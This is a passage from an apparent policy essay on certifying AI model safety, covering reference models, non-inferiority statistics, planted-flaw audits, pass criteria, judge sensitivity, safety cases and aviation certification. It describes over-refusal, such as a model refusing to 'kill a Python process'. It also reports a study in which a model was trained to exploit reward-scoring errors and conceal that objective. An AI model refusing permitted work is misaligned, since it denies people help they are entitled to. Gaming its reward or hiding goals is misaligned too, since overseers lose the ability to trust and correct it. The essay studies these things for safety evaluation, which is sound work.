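In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a newer reference model developed with TU Delft. ReD can swerve as well as brake, and it can slow down before a conflict starts, which partly answers Koopman. It grew out of research on how drivers update their expectations when something surprises them. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) tested a model of this kind on a braking car ahead, an oncoming car that strays across, and a car that fails to yield at a junction. The model reproduced a wide range of known human behaviour. Waymo has released research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can check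 the work, but a commercial certifier would presumably need separate permission to use the code.

### What generic medicines add

Drug regulators have long experience with baselines. To approve a generic pill, the FDA usually requires a study in which a few dozen volunteers take both the generic and the brand-name product. Researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration peaks. For both measures, they divide the generic's average by the brand's and calculate a 90 percent confidence interval, the range of ratios that fits the data. The whole interval must lie between 80 and 125 percent. These limits are symmetrical as ratios, because 100/80 equals 125/100.

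In practice, a generic's average has to be much closer to the original drug's than 20 percent, because the whole interval must fall within the limits. People often misread the rule as allowing a generic to be 20 percent weaker. A generic that measures 93 percent, with an interval from 86 to 101, passes, but one that measures 88 percent, with an interval from 78 to 99, fails because its interval extends below 80. Davit and colleagues (2009) reviewed 2,070 such studies and found an average difference of only about 4 percent.

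The reference is stable because it is a particular product that the FDA has designated. New generics are compared with that product, not with earlier generics. This matters because two generics can each be equivalent to the brand but not to each other. For example, a generic that delivers 90 percent as much of the drug as the brand and another that delivers 110 percent may both pass, yet the second delivers 22 percent more than the first.

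AI regulators can borrow only so much from this. A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug, so if the blood levels match, doctors have good reason to expect the same effects. Two AI models with the same rate of harmful answers have no common ingredient, so matching rates don't give regulators the same reason to expect similar effects. The models might fail on completely different questions, or one model's harmful answers might be far more useful to an attacker. A certifier therefore has to read the harmful answers as well as count them.

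### The arithmetic of "no worse than"

Take the earlier example, with a harmful-answer rate of 1 percent for the reference and a non-inferiority margin of half a percentage point. Testers want no more than a 5 percent chance of passing a candidate whose true rate is 1.5 percent, right at the margin. They also want an 80 percent chance of passing a candidate that is exactly as safe as the reference, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The standard formula gives the number of prompts for each model:

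n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,900

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent error and the 80 percent power. The middle bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance. The margin is squared, so halving it to a quarter of a point would require four times as many prompts, about 19,600 per model.

With 4,900 prompts each, the reference would give about 49 harmful answers. If it gave exactly 49, the candidate could give at most 56 and still pass. A candidate with a true rate of 1.3 percent would pass only about a quarter of the time, even though that rate is within the margin. Even a candidate exactly as safe as the reference would fail one time in five. Raising the power to 90 percent would halve that failure rate but require about 6,800 prompts per model.

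A fixed reference reduces the amount of testing needed over time. Testers can run it once on a very large number of prompts, so that chance hardly affects its score. Each candidate then needs only about 2,450 prompts for the same error rates, provided that the prompts and the grading stay the same. These figures also assume that the prompts are drawn independently from the kind of misuse the regulator cares about. Testers would learn much less from asking 490 questions ten times each than from asking 4,900 different ones.

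Somebody has to decide whether the model's benefits justify the extra harmful answers a margin allows, because no formula can determine the right margin. If the reference model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of dangerous prompts, a margin of half a percentage point allows 50 percent more. For a million dangerous prompts, that would mean 15,000 harmful answers instead of 10,000.

Careless testing also makes the candidate more likely to pass. Suppose skilled testers get harmful answers from the reference 1 percent of the time and from the candidate 3 percent, so the candidate should clearly fail. Less skilled testers might get a tenth as many from each, or 0.1 and 0.3 percent. That gap is well inside the margin, and the candidate would pass about 95 percent of the time. Drug researchers worry about the same effect, because a badly run trial can make a weak drug look as good as an effective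 one.

### How the standard can slip

If each certified model becomes the reference for the next one, small losses add up, an effect medical statisticians call "biocreep". Suppose the first model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time, and each new model's rate is 0.4 percentage points higher than the last, which is within the margin. After five generations the rate has tripled to 3 percent, and every model has a valid certificate.

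The test above would reject most of these models at first, because a candidate that is 0.4 points worse has only about a 12 percent chance of passing. But a developer that could submit six slightly different versions, each with an independent chance, would have better than even odds of getting at least one through. The simplest remedy is the FDA's, which is to compare every candidate with the original reference. The fifth model, at 3 percent, would almost certainly fail against the original's 1 percent. A scheme could also set a maximum rate that applies regardless of the current reference's rate.

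The European Union already has such a rule for AI. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, lets a company skip outside testing of a new model for a given risk if the model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The company must know the reference model well and foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that add no material risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or do the full assessment.

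The capability condition covers a danger that a harmful-answer rate can miss. A much more capable model might give harmful answers as rarely as the reference model, but each one could do more damage. The condition also makes the shortcut of little use for frontier models, which companies usually release because they are more capable than their predecessors.

The code also seems to limit drift by requiring a new reference to have gone through the full risk assessment, so a model that took the shortcut should not qualify. Models that were on the market before the code's publication are an exception. They can serve as references without the full assessment if the company understands them and has no reasonable grounds to consider their risks unacceptable. This exception helped companies start using the rule, but some references may have had less checking than the name "safe reference model" suggests.

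### Planting flaws to test the tests

A certifier can check whether its test battery works by running it on models with known faults. Engineers call an object used this way a calibration sample. An airport can check its baggage screeners similarly, by sending a fake weapon through the scanner.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scores answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 such errors, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and then had it practise exploiting some of them. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

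Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. This suggests that a certifier should ask for more access than an ordinary customer has. But the result is weak evidence about how often audits succeed, because with three successes in four attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 99 percent.

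Automated auditors did worse on the same model. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of its investigations. The figure rose to 42 percent when the researchers combined the findings of many investigations. A certifier that used a single run of such an agent instead of human auditors would usually have missed this flaw.

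*AuditBench* (2026) is closer to what a certifier would need, because it contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Auditors caught flaws more easily when researchers had planted them by training the models on invented documents rather than on examples of the behaviour. The detection rate therefore depends on how the flaws are planted, and real flaws may be harder to find than any planted ones. A certifier should plant flaws in several ways and keep the details secret. It should also include models without planted flaws, because otherwise a set of tests that failed every model would have a perfect detection rate and no visible false alarms.

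The best reason for a government to pay for a reference model is probably that scientists can plant flaws in it and check whether the tests find them. Unlike the other uses, this one only requires scientists to know what they changed, so the reference model does not have to be safe or up to date. It also addresses careless testing, because a set of tests that misses the planted flaws should not be used to pass any model.

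### Checking actions against a model of the world

Related research would replace the reference AI with a description of the world. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber explain the approach, which they developed with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. In this approach, a world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks each proposed action before the system carries it out.

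An AI that helps run a power grid might propose shutting down a line for repairs. The world model would predict the load on the other lines, and the specification would set the maximum each can carry. The verifier would block the plan if the chance of an overload were above, say, one in a million, and nobody would need to understand how the AI came up with the plan.

Ammann compares this with bridge building. By Ammann's account, about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while engineers today can calculate the tiny probability that a bridge will collapse under a given load. Testing alone may never give that kind of assurance for AI, because testers cannot try every case, a deceptive model could hide its faults, and a powerful system might change the world in ways that make old tests irrelevant.

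The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, but there is a 1 percent chance that the world model omits something important. The real risk could then be as high as about 1 percent, almost all of it from the possible omission.

Zou (2026) asks in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* how anyone would know that a world model is good enough. A model trained on driving data may learn that crashes are more common in fog. To support a safety claim, it would also have to show what happens to a particular car when fog weakens its sensors. Accurate predictions in ordinary conditions do not establish that the model can do this.

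Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a world model made from a neural network would be as hard to validate as the AI it checks. Worden imagines a calculator that looks up each product in a huge table of unknown origin. If it gets 120 multiplications right, nobody can be sure about the next one, whereas a simple theory of how a calculator works covers every pair of numbers. Worden goes too far in concluding that a passed test proves nothing beyond itself, since passing a random sample of questions does limit the likely error rate on similar ones. But such a pass gives no protection against an attacker who searches for the wrong entries.

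The other problem is that many harms from AI depend on what people do with it, so Worden argues that a world model has to cover the social world as well as the physical one. To check an answer about viruses, it would have to predict who is asking and what that person will do next. No such model exists, so the approach is much more promising for power grids and industrial robots than for a general-purpose chatbot. Ammann and Goldhaber themselves present it as one safety measure among several.

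### Keeping the reference current

A reference AI is a file, so it does not wear out, but the tests around it change. Prompts leak onto the internet, testers learn new techniques, and the software that grades the answers gets updates. Measurement scientists have long experience with instruments that change without anybody noticing. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes one solution from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

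Industrial thermometers called thermocouples become less accurate after long exposure to high heat. The laboratory built one containing a small piece of metal that melts at a known temperature. While the metal melts, the reading stays level. If the reading levels off at the wrong temperature, the user knows how far the instrument has drifted and can correct it.

A frozen reference model could do the same for a test battery. If it gave harmful answers to 1 percent of the prompts last year and 2 percent of the same prompts this year, the testing must have changed, since the model did not. Testers can then look for the cause before they judge any candidate. This works only if the keeper preserves the model's settings and software along with its weights, because a change in any of them can alter the answers.

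Adel and colleagues also stress that a measurement without a stated uncertainty is incomplete. A reference model should therefore come with a range for its harmful-answer rate and a record of the prompts and graders used to measure it.

The laboratory that built the reference model is a poor choice to look after it, especially if it also sells models, because it would gain from a baseline that its own products meet more easily than its rivals' do. A national measurement institute has less at stake and already does similar work for physical standards. The Centre for AI Measurement at the UK's National Physical Laboratory is a natural candidate. It would need secure computers for the reference model and the models with planted flaws, and staff who understand biological and cyber threats as well as statistics.

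The keeper would eventually have to replace the reference model, because an old model cannot serve as a baseline for abilities it lacks. The new model should have its own full safety assessment, since relying only on a comparison with the old one would let the standard slip. The keeper should then run both models on the same prompts for a period, publish how their results differ, and keep the old model to check the tests.

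## Turning open-ended behaviour into a pass criterion

Almost everyone agrees that an AI model should not give serious help to someone planning mass harm. To test for this, somebody must first decide what counts as mass harm, which requests to try, and how to distinguish serious help from information already in textbooks. These decisions can affect the verdict as much as the model's behaviour does.

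Suppose a regulator asks two officials, Ana and Ben, to write the criterion separately. Both start from the earlier example, in which no more than 1 percent of the answers to 500 hazardous questions may be useful to an amateur. They come back with these drafts:

| Choice | Ana's draft | Ben's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A biological or chemical attack that kills thousands | Any attack that kills more than 50 people |
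| Operating domain | The public chat service, with its filters on | The model itself, with the filters off |
| Requests | 500 questions, each asked once | 500 questions, each reworded ten ways |
| Scoring rule | Harmful if an amateur could not find the same help in an hour of searching | Harmful if the answer contains any specific, usable step |
| Threshold | 1 percent | 1 percent, and no complete set of instructions |
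| Allowed uncertainty | The measured rate must meet the limit | The highest plausible rate must meet the limit |
| Result within a quarter point of the limit | Certify, and retest within six months | Refuse until further tests settle it |

Under Ana's draft, 4 of the model's 500 answers count as harmful. That is 0.8 percent, so the model gets its certificate. Replacing any one of Ana's choices with Ben's could make the model fail.

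### How each choice changes the verdict

Ana's draft counts only harm from biological and chemical weapons, so a model that is very good at breaking into hospital computers could still pass. Ben's draft covers hacking too, but testers would need experts on explosives, poisons and hacking, and somebody would have to guess how many people each attack might kill. Researchers disagree about as widely over which harms to count. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that one influential paper counts only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, while another includes help with making weapons.

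The definition must also specify the attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make known weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the higher threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification.

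The wording of a threshold can change the verdict. In its published assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the higher threshold, but that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If that threshold had been worded as "significantly helps" instead of "replaces a specialist", the same evidence would have led to the opposite verdict.

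Ana's and Ben's drafts differ in their operating domain. Ana tests the service that the public will use, and Ben tests the underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Ben's draft would give both versions the same verdict, while Ana's might pass Fable and fail Mythos.

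Ana's approach fits the view of Jeffrey Snover (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that AI is a component and that people should make the whole system safe. But her certificate would mean nothing if a thief copied the model and ran it without the filters. Ben's draft has the opposite fault, because it would keep a product off the market even if its filters worked perfectly.

Ben counts a question as failed if any of its ten rewordings gets a harmful answer, since a determined attacker would keep trying. If each rewording had an independent 0.8 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, about 7.7 percent of the questions would fail (1 − 0.992<sup>10</sup>). The attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) similarly argues that benchmarks cannot detect whether a small rewording of a harmless request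 turns an answer into a refusal if they score each prompt separately.

The rate of harmful answers also depends on the subject of the questions. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 openly available models on several sets of prompts. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small Chinese model, gave harmful answers to 29.7 percent of the toxic prompts in one set, 12.4 percent in another and 0.2 percent in a third, which covers hate speech. An average can also hide a weakness concentrated in one subject. For example, all four harmful answers in Ana's test might be about the same nerve agent.

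Ana does not count help that an amateur could easily find anyway, but Ben does, because putting scattered facts in the right order also helps. If Ben's rule raised the number of harmful answers from 4 to 11, the rate would be 2.2 percent and the model would fail.

Even if Ana and Ben agreed on a definition, the score would depend on who applied it. Testers often use another AI model as the judge, because people cannot read so many answers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge the same answers with 12 versions of its instructions, all using the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. It was 15.3 percent with a version that called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and 33.3 percent with one that had broadly the same meaning but called it a "seasoned content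 safety specialist".

Chemical and biological questions were much less sensitive to the wording than copyright questions, but their rate still moved by 4.3 percentage points, more than four times Ana's limit. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the experiment does not show which instructions were most accurate.

Changing the judge has similar effects. Al Hasan and Biswas found that one judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful-answer rate of 0.11 percent and another gave it 1.12 percent, so the model would pass a 1 percent limit with the first judge and fail with the second. Some of the disagreement is about policy. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), one judge marked most answers in a category as unsafe because it treated AI advice in regulated fields as unsafe in itself. The regulator should decide whether such advice counts as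 unsafe, and should fix the judge and its instructions in the criterion. Experts should also mark a sample of the answers by hand, because a consistent judge can still be wrong.

Neither official can derive the 1 percent threshold from anything. The threshold also counts a vague hint and a complete set of instructions as equally bad. Ben's extra condition addresses the worst case, because the model would fail it if even one of the four harmful answers contained complete instructions.

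Two pass criteria with the same limit can allow different amounts of uncertainty. If a model gives 4 harmful answers out of 500, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8 percent. Ana's and Ben's drafts both set the limit at 1 percent, but Ana's allows up to five harmful answers, while Ben's allows at most one.

At 0.8 percent, the model is close enough to the limit for Ana to certify it and Ben to refuse. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that some of its models had clearly approached its preset thresholds but it could not tell whether they had passed them. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A company can take that precaution and publish its doubts, as Anthropic did when it called Claude Sonnet 5's help to would-be weapon makers "limited" but uncertain. A licensing agency has to decide whether the model can go on sale, so it needs a rule for doubtful cases before it sees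 any results. Otherwise, officials will have to invent one while a company is waiting to launch.

A regulator could try both drafts on ten existing models before adopting either. Any differences between the verdicts would show officials which of their choices matter most, while no company has much to lose from the results.

### A model that refuses everything

Like the earlier weapons test, Ana's and Ben's drafts would both give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything.

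Real models have come close to this. When Al Hasan and Biswas asked Llama-2 how to "kill a Python process", which means to stop a running program, it refused to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes a safety method that would score very well on a harm-only criterion, because it let only about 5 percent of attacks succeed, but it also refused 76 percent of harmless requests that looked suspicious.

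Kim and Kumar (2026) explain in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety training often increases needless refusals. They train a model to explore harmful lines of thought before it gives a safe answer, which helps it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refuses fewer harmless requests does not necessarily answer more harmful ones. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the two behaviours were almost uncorrelated. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 41 percent of the harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 12 percent of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-32B almost never did either.

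This suggests that a regulator can demand both safety and usefulness, although the evidence comes from fairly small models and mostly covers offensive or everyday subjects. Virology is harder because a student and a terrorist may type exactly the same question, and no training can teach a model to tell them apart from the words alone.

Some researchers combine the two kinds of error in a single score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful requests that the model refuses) with precision (the share of its refusals that are justified). A model that refuses everything has perfect recall. On 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, half of its refusals are justified, so its F1 is 0.67. With the same 500 harmful requests and only 50 harmless ones, its F1 would be 0.95.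 A developer could therefore raise the score without changing the model by including fewer harmless requests in the test.

Two separate limits would be safer, such as 1 percent for harmful answers and 5 percent for refusals of legitimate biology questions. Testers would also have to look for less obvious forms of refusal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that Fable 5 hands users over to an older model, Opus 4.8, for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Because the user still gets an answer, a test that counts only refusals would miss these handovers.

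### Limits on ability, comparisons and procedures

Ana's and Ben's drafts both limit how often a model behaves badly. A regulator could instead limit what the model is able to do. For example, a model might fail if it matched professional virologists at fixing failed laboratory experiments. Such a limit still protects the public if somebody steals the model or removes its filters, but it also rules out a model that could help develop vaccines.

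It is also hard to tell whether a model has reached the ceiling. Anthropic wrote in February that its models passed most of the biology tests that are quick to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not establish that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available before such studies finish.

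Comparing the model with a reference avoids some of the problems with scoring, because a harsh judge lowers both models' scores. In Zhang's experiment, the ranking of the six models was much more stable than their scores, and the least safe model nearly always came last. But models of similar safety often swapped ranks when the instructions changed. A non-inferiority test has to compare models of similar safety, so it would still need a fixed judge.

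A regulator can also prescribe a procedure, such as requiring the developer to let outside biologists attack the model for 200 hours and then fix what they find. Like other design requirements, this is fairly easy to check, but a company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. Feakins and colleagues nevertheless argue that the development process deserves more attention than it gets in AI. They think aircraft are safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, and that testing is only one of the steps.

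### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. The developer writes the argument, and the regulator decides whether it is convincing.

Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety argument for a frontier model. Its main claim is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. Under this claim, they list two dangers: that the model could help somebody make weapons, and that it might only pretend to share its developers' goals. For each danger, the developer argues that its precautions during development, at release and afterwards are adequate. Test results and other evidence support each part of the argument.

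For weapons, the reasoning might start with dangerous information in the training data that the developer cannot completely remove. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a named person has to accept it or pay for more precautions. British safety regulation uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer can stop once the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

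In a safety case, Ana's result would be only one piece of evidence. The developer would also have to explain why those 500 questions resemble what an attacker would ask and why the filters would still work next month. A critic could then challenge each step, which is much harder when the public sees only a score.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer chooses the evidence and has a reason to be persuasive. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that only justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues worry that safety cases for AI could become paper safety, because most of them focus on why a finished model seems safe to release and include little about how the developer made it safe. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

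The verdict also depends on who reads the case. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, because nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will settle the question. It admits that people may have very different views about what makes a good risk assessment. Ana and Ben would probably disagree about a safety case as much as they did about the criterion, and the developer would find it harder to know beforehand what would satisfy them. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying a second team to write the strongest case against release. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, similarly want a safety argument to face systematic challenge before anyone relies on it.

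### Making developers predict their model

The strictest idea is to approve a model only if its developers can predict what it will do. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as turntrout, proposed this in a 2023 post called *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*

Under Turner's proposal, the government would give the developers a few hundred new prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". The developers would have to predict the model's most likely next words and their probabilities, for example a 4 percent chance of "unlocked", without running the model. They could not use other AI systems for this unless they could predict those equally well. They would pass if their average error stayed within a fixed tolerance.

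Nobody could pass such a test by guessing, so companies would have a strong commercial reason to study how their models work. A slightly modified model would also be easy to approve if its developers understood the change.

Probably nobody could pass the test. Turner thought that passing it for even a tiny model, with two layers and 6.3 million parameters, would take serious effort and a research breakthrough. A test of single-word predictions might also miss a danger that appears only over a long task. Turner soon stopped regarding the test as sufficient for release, and withdrew the proposal in March 2024, no longer believing that models trained to predict text would become deceptive. That removes Turner's main reason for wanting such a strict rule, but it does not affect the argument that good predictions are evidence of understanding.

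In a much easier version, a regulator could ask the developer to forecast how often its model will give harmful answers to unseen questions. If the developer predicted 0.5 percent and the testers found 4 percent, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the rest of the developer's safety argument.

### The argument that no test can predict a neural network

Most of these criteria assume that a model's behaviour in tests indicates how it will behave later. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators have no scientific basis for this assumption.

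The paper first argues that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because the forces are smaller. The regulator can therefore use physics to draw conclusions about many crashes from one test. Similarly, biological theory about how body weight affects a drug helps researchers choose patients who represent future ones. The real theories are less complete than these examples suggest, and the paper accepts that approved drugs can have unexplained side effects.

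No such theory exists for large neural networks. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits the data, and nobody can say which features of a request produced the answer. Researchers therefore do not know which test questions would represent the rest.

The paper gives the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test happened to contain the word "help" and no safe request did, a model that had learned only to refuse sentences containing that word would get a perfect score. It would then answer a child who said "provide instructions for building a bomb". In a similar real case, a ten-year-old wanted a challenge, and a home assistant told the child to touch a live plug with a penny.

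A tester could instead try the toy on a random sample of what children really say to it. If 30 percent of dangerous requests did not contain "help", the chance that 50 randomly chosen ones all contained it would be less than one in 50 million. The test would almost certainly expose the shortcut without requiring a theory of neural networks. Opinion polls also rely on random sampling and need no causal theory of how people vote.

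Stanovsky and colleagues respond that developers keep adjusting their models until they pass, so the models learn the quirks of the test, even when the test is hidden. This is a good reason to use new questions for every model, but it does not justify the much stronger claim that no benchmark, however large, provides any evidence about future behaviour.

Their argument is much more convincing when the requests come from an attacker. As with the calculator that looks up its answers in a table, a random sample gives no protection against someone who searches for failures, perhaps using tricks invented after the testers drew the sample. A good theory of the model might give some protection.

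The argument for understanding a system as well as testing it is also convincing for very rare failures. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for that long again without failing. If engineers already have good reason to be 95 percent confident that the system contains no faults, the same test supports a prediction about ten times as long. Understanding therefore makes a test more informative, but a test still has some value without it. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can yet understand AI systems well enough to have this kind of confidence in them. They would rather surround the AI with simpler systems that engineers can check, and trust the AI itself as little as possible.

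Stanovsky and colleagues recommend that a person oversee every high-risk use of AI, whatever the test scores, and that low-risk products carry warning labels. Human oversight makes sense for a medical device or a border post, but it does not help with weapons, because there the person using the model is the danger.

### The argument that safety needs a stated range

David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, raises a more basic objection in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. The paper compares a model with a metal rod, which its manufacturer rates for a certain load, temperature and length of time. The rod fails if it bends under those conditions, and the rating does not apply if a builder uses the rod outside them. Language models have no such rating, so Manheim argues that nobody can meaningfully call one safe, or even "good enough for consumer use".

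One reader objected that a rod is just as strong whether or not anybody has written a standard for it. Another noted that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is dangerous, even though there is no safety standard for bears. Manheim agreed that a thing can be safe without our knowing it, and suggested the narrower claim that if nobody can state how a system might be unsafe in some respect, nobody can claim that it is safe in that respect.

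Another objection was that a failed attempt to elicit dangerous behaviour is useful evidence even if nobody has written a standard. Before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, a research group called ARC tried to get the model to do dangerous things and failed. ARC would probably have succeeded if this had been easy, so its failure is some evidence that it is hard. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and testers would detect the danger 70 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 7 percent.

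Manheim is right about certificates, because a certificate is a public claim, and nobody can check or disprove a claim that a model is "safe" unless it specifies the harm, the users and the conditions. But the objectors are also right that testers often discover dangers by exploring. A regulator that waited for a complete standard before testing would have to write that standard without knowing what exploration would have found.

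For some products, a regulator can largely meet both Manheim's requirements and those of Stanovsky and colleagues. A bank's customer-service chatbot has a narrow range of uses and receives a fairly stable mix of questions, so testers can sample those questions and report an error rate that should hold until the product or its customers change. For Ana's weapons criterion, the regulator can name the harm and the conditions but cannot sample the attackers. The certificate should therefore state how skilled the testers were, how long they tried and what access they had, so that readers can judge how much weight to give their failure to get dangerous help.

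## Checking the record: aircraft, medicines and driverless cars

Nobody has a complete definition of a safe aircraft, medicine or car, yet governments license all three. The American schemes for aircraft and medicines have long records of successes and failures. California's scheme for driverless cars is much younger, but it licenses AI systems that act in public.

### The one-in-a-billion target for aircraft

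Many of the criteria for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a new aircraft design, are physical tests. For example, the wing must withstand one and a half times the heaviest load that engineers expect in service, and a full cabin must be able to evacuate in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked.

Under the strictest criterion, each failure that could destroy the aircraft may happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record of the time. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's own systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided that rate equally among them to get one per billion hours for each.

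No manufacturer can run enough test flights to show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 270 years to fly that long, and the test flights for a new airliner total a few thousand hours. Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is a tenth of the rate allowed. But if one in every 1,000 pump failures also disables the other pump, for example because dirty fluid has reached both, the aircraft will lose both about once in 50 million hours, which is 20 times the rate allowed. Much of the engineers' work is therefore looking for causes of failure that two parts share.

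Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate of this kind. Regulators look instead at how the company wrote it. The usual standard, DO-178C, requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). An inspector should be able to start from any requirement and find the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Nobody can convert these records into a number of failures per hour, but they are evidence that the engineers understood what they built.

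*Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, an army helicopter hit an airliner near Washington and 67 people died. The airliner's design was not at fault, and a type certificate doesn't cover the traffic around an airport. The low number of deaths in the earlier years also owed a lot to pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to certification.

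### The 737 MAX and an untested assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had a valid type certificate when two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like the older models, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

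Boeing had considered an unwanted push from MCAS in its safety analysis. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and cut power to the tail's motor, as they would for similar faults on older 737s. Under that assumption the failure was not catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply and Boeing could rely on a single sensor.

Boeing could have tested this properly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing's simulator trials moved the tail as MCAS would but did not reproduce the broken sensor that would trigger MCAS. On the real flights, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had to pick out one fault among several alarms. According to a House of Representatives investigation, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than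 ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, while federal guidance assumed four seconds.

The software did what Boeing had specified, but the requirement was wrong. It would still have been wrong if perfect DO-178C records had traced every line of code to a requirement.

The FAA was badly placed to notice the mistaken assumption. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. It initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and eventually 79 of 91. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one go from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know how much the system had changed, and Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived them. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA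 had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Delegation left fewer people outside Boeing who might have questioned the assumption, though it did not cause the mistake.

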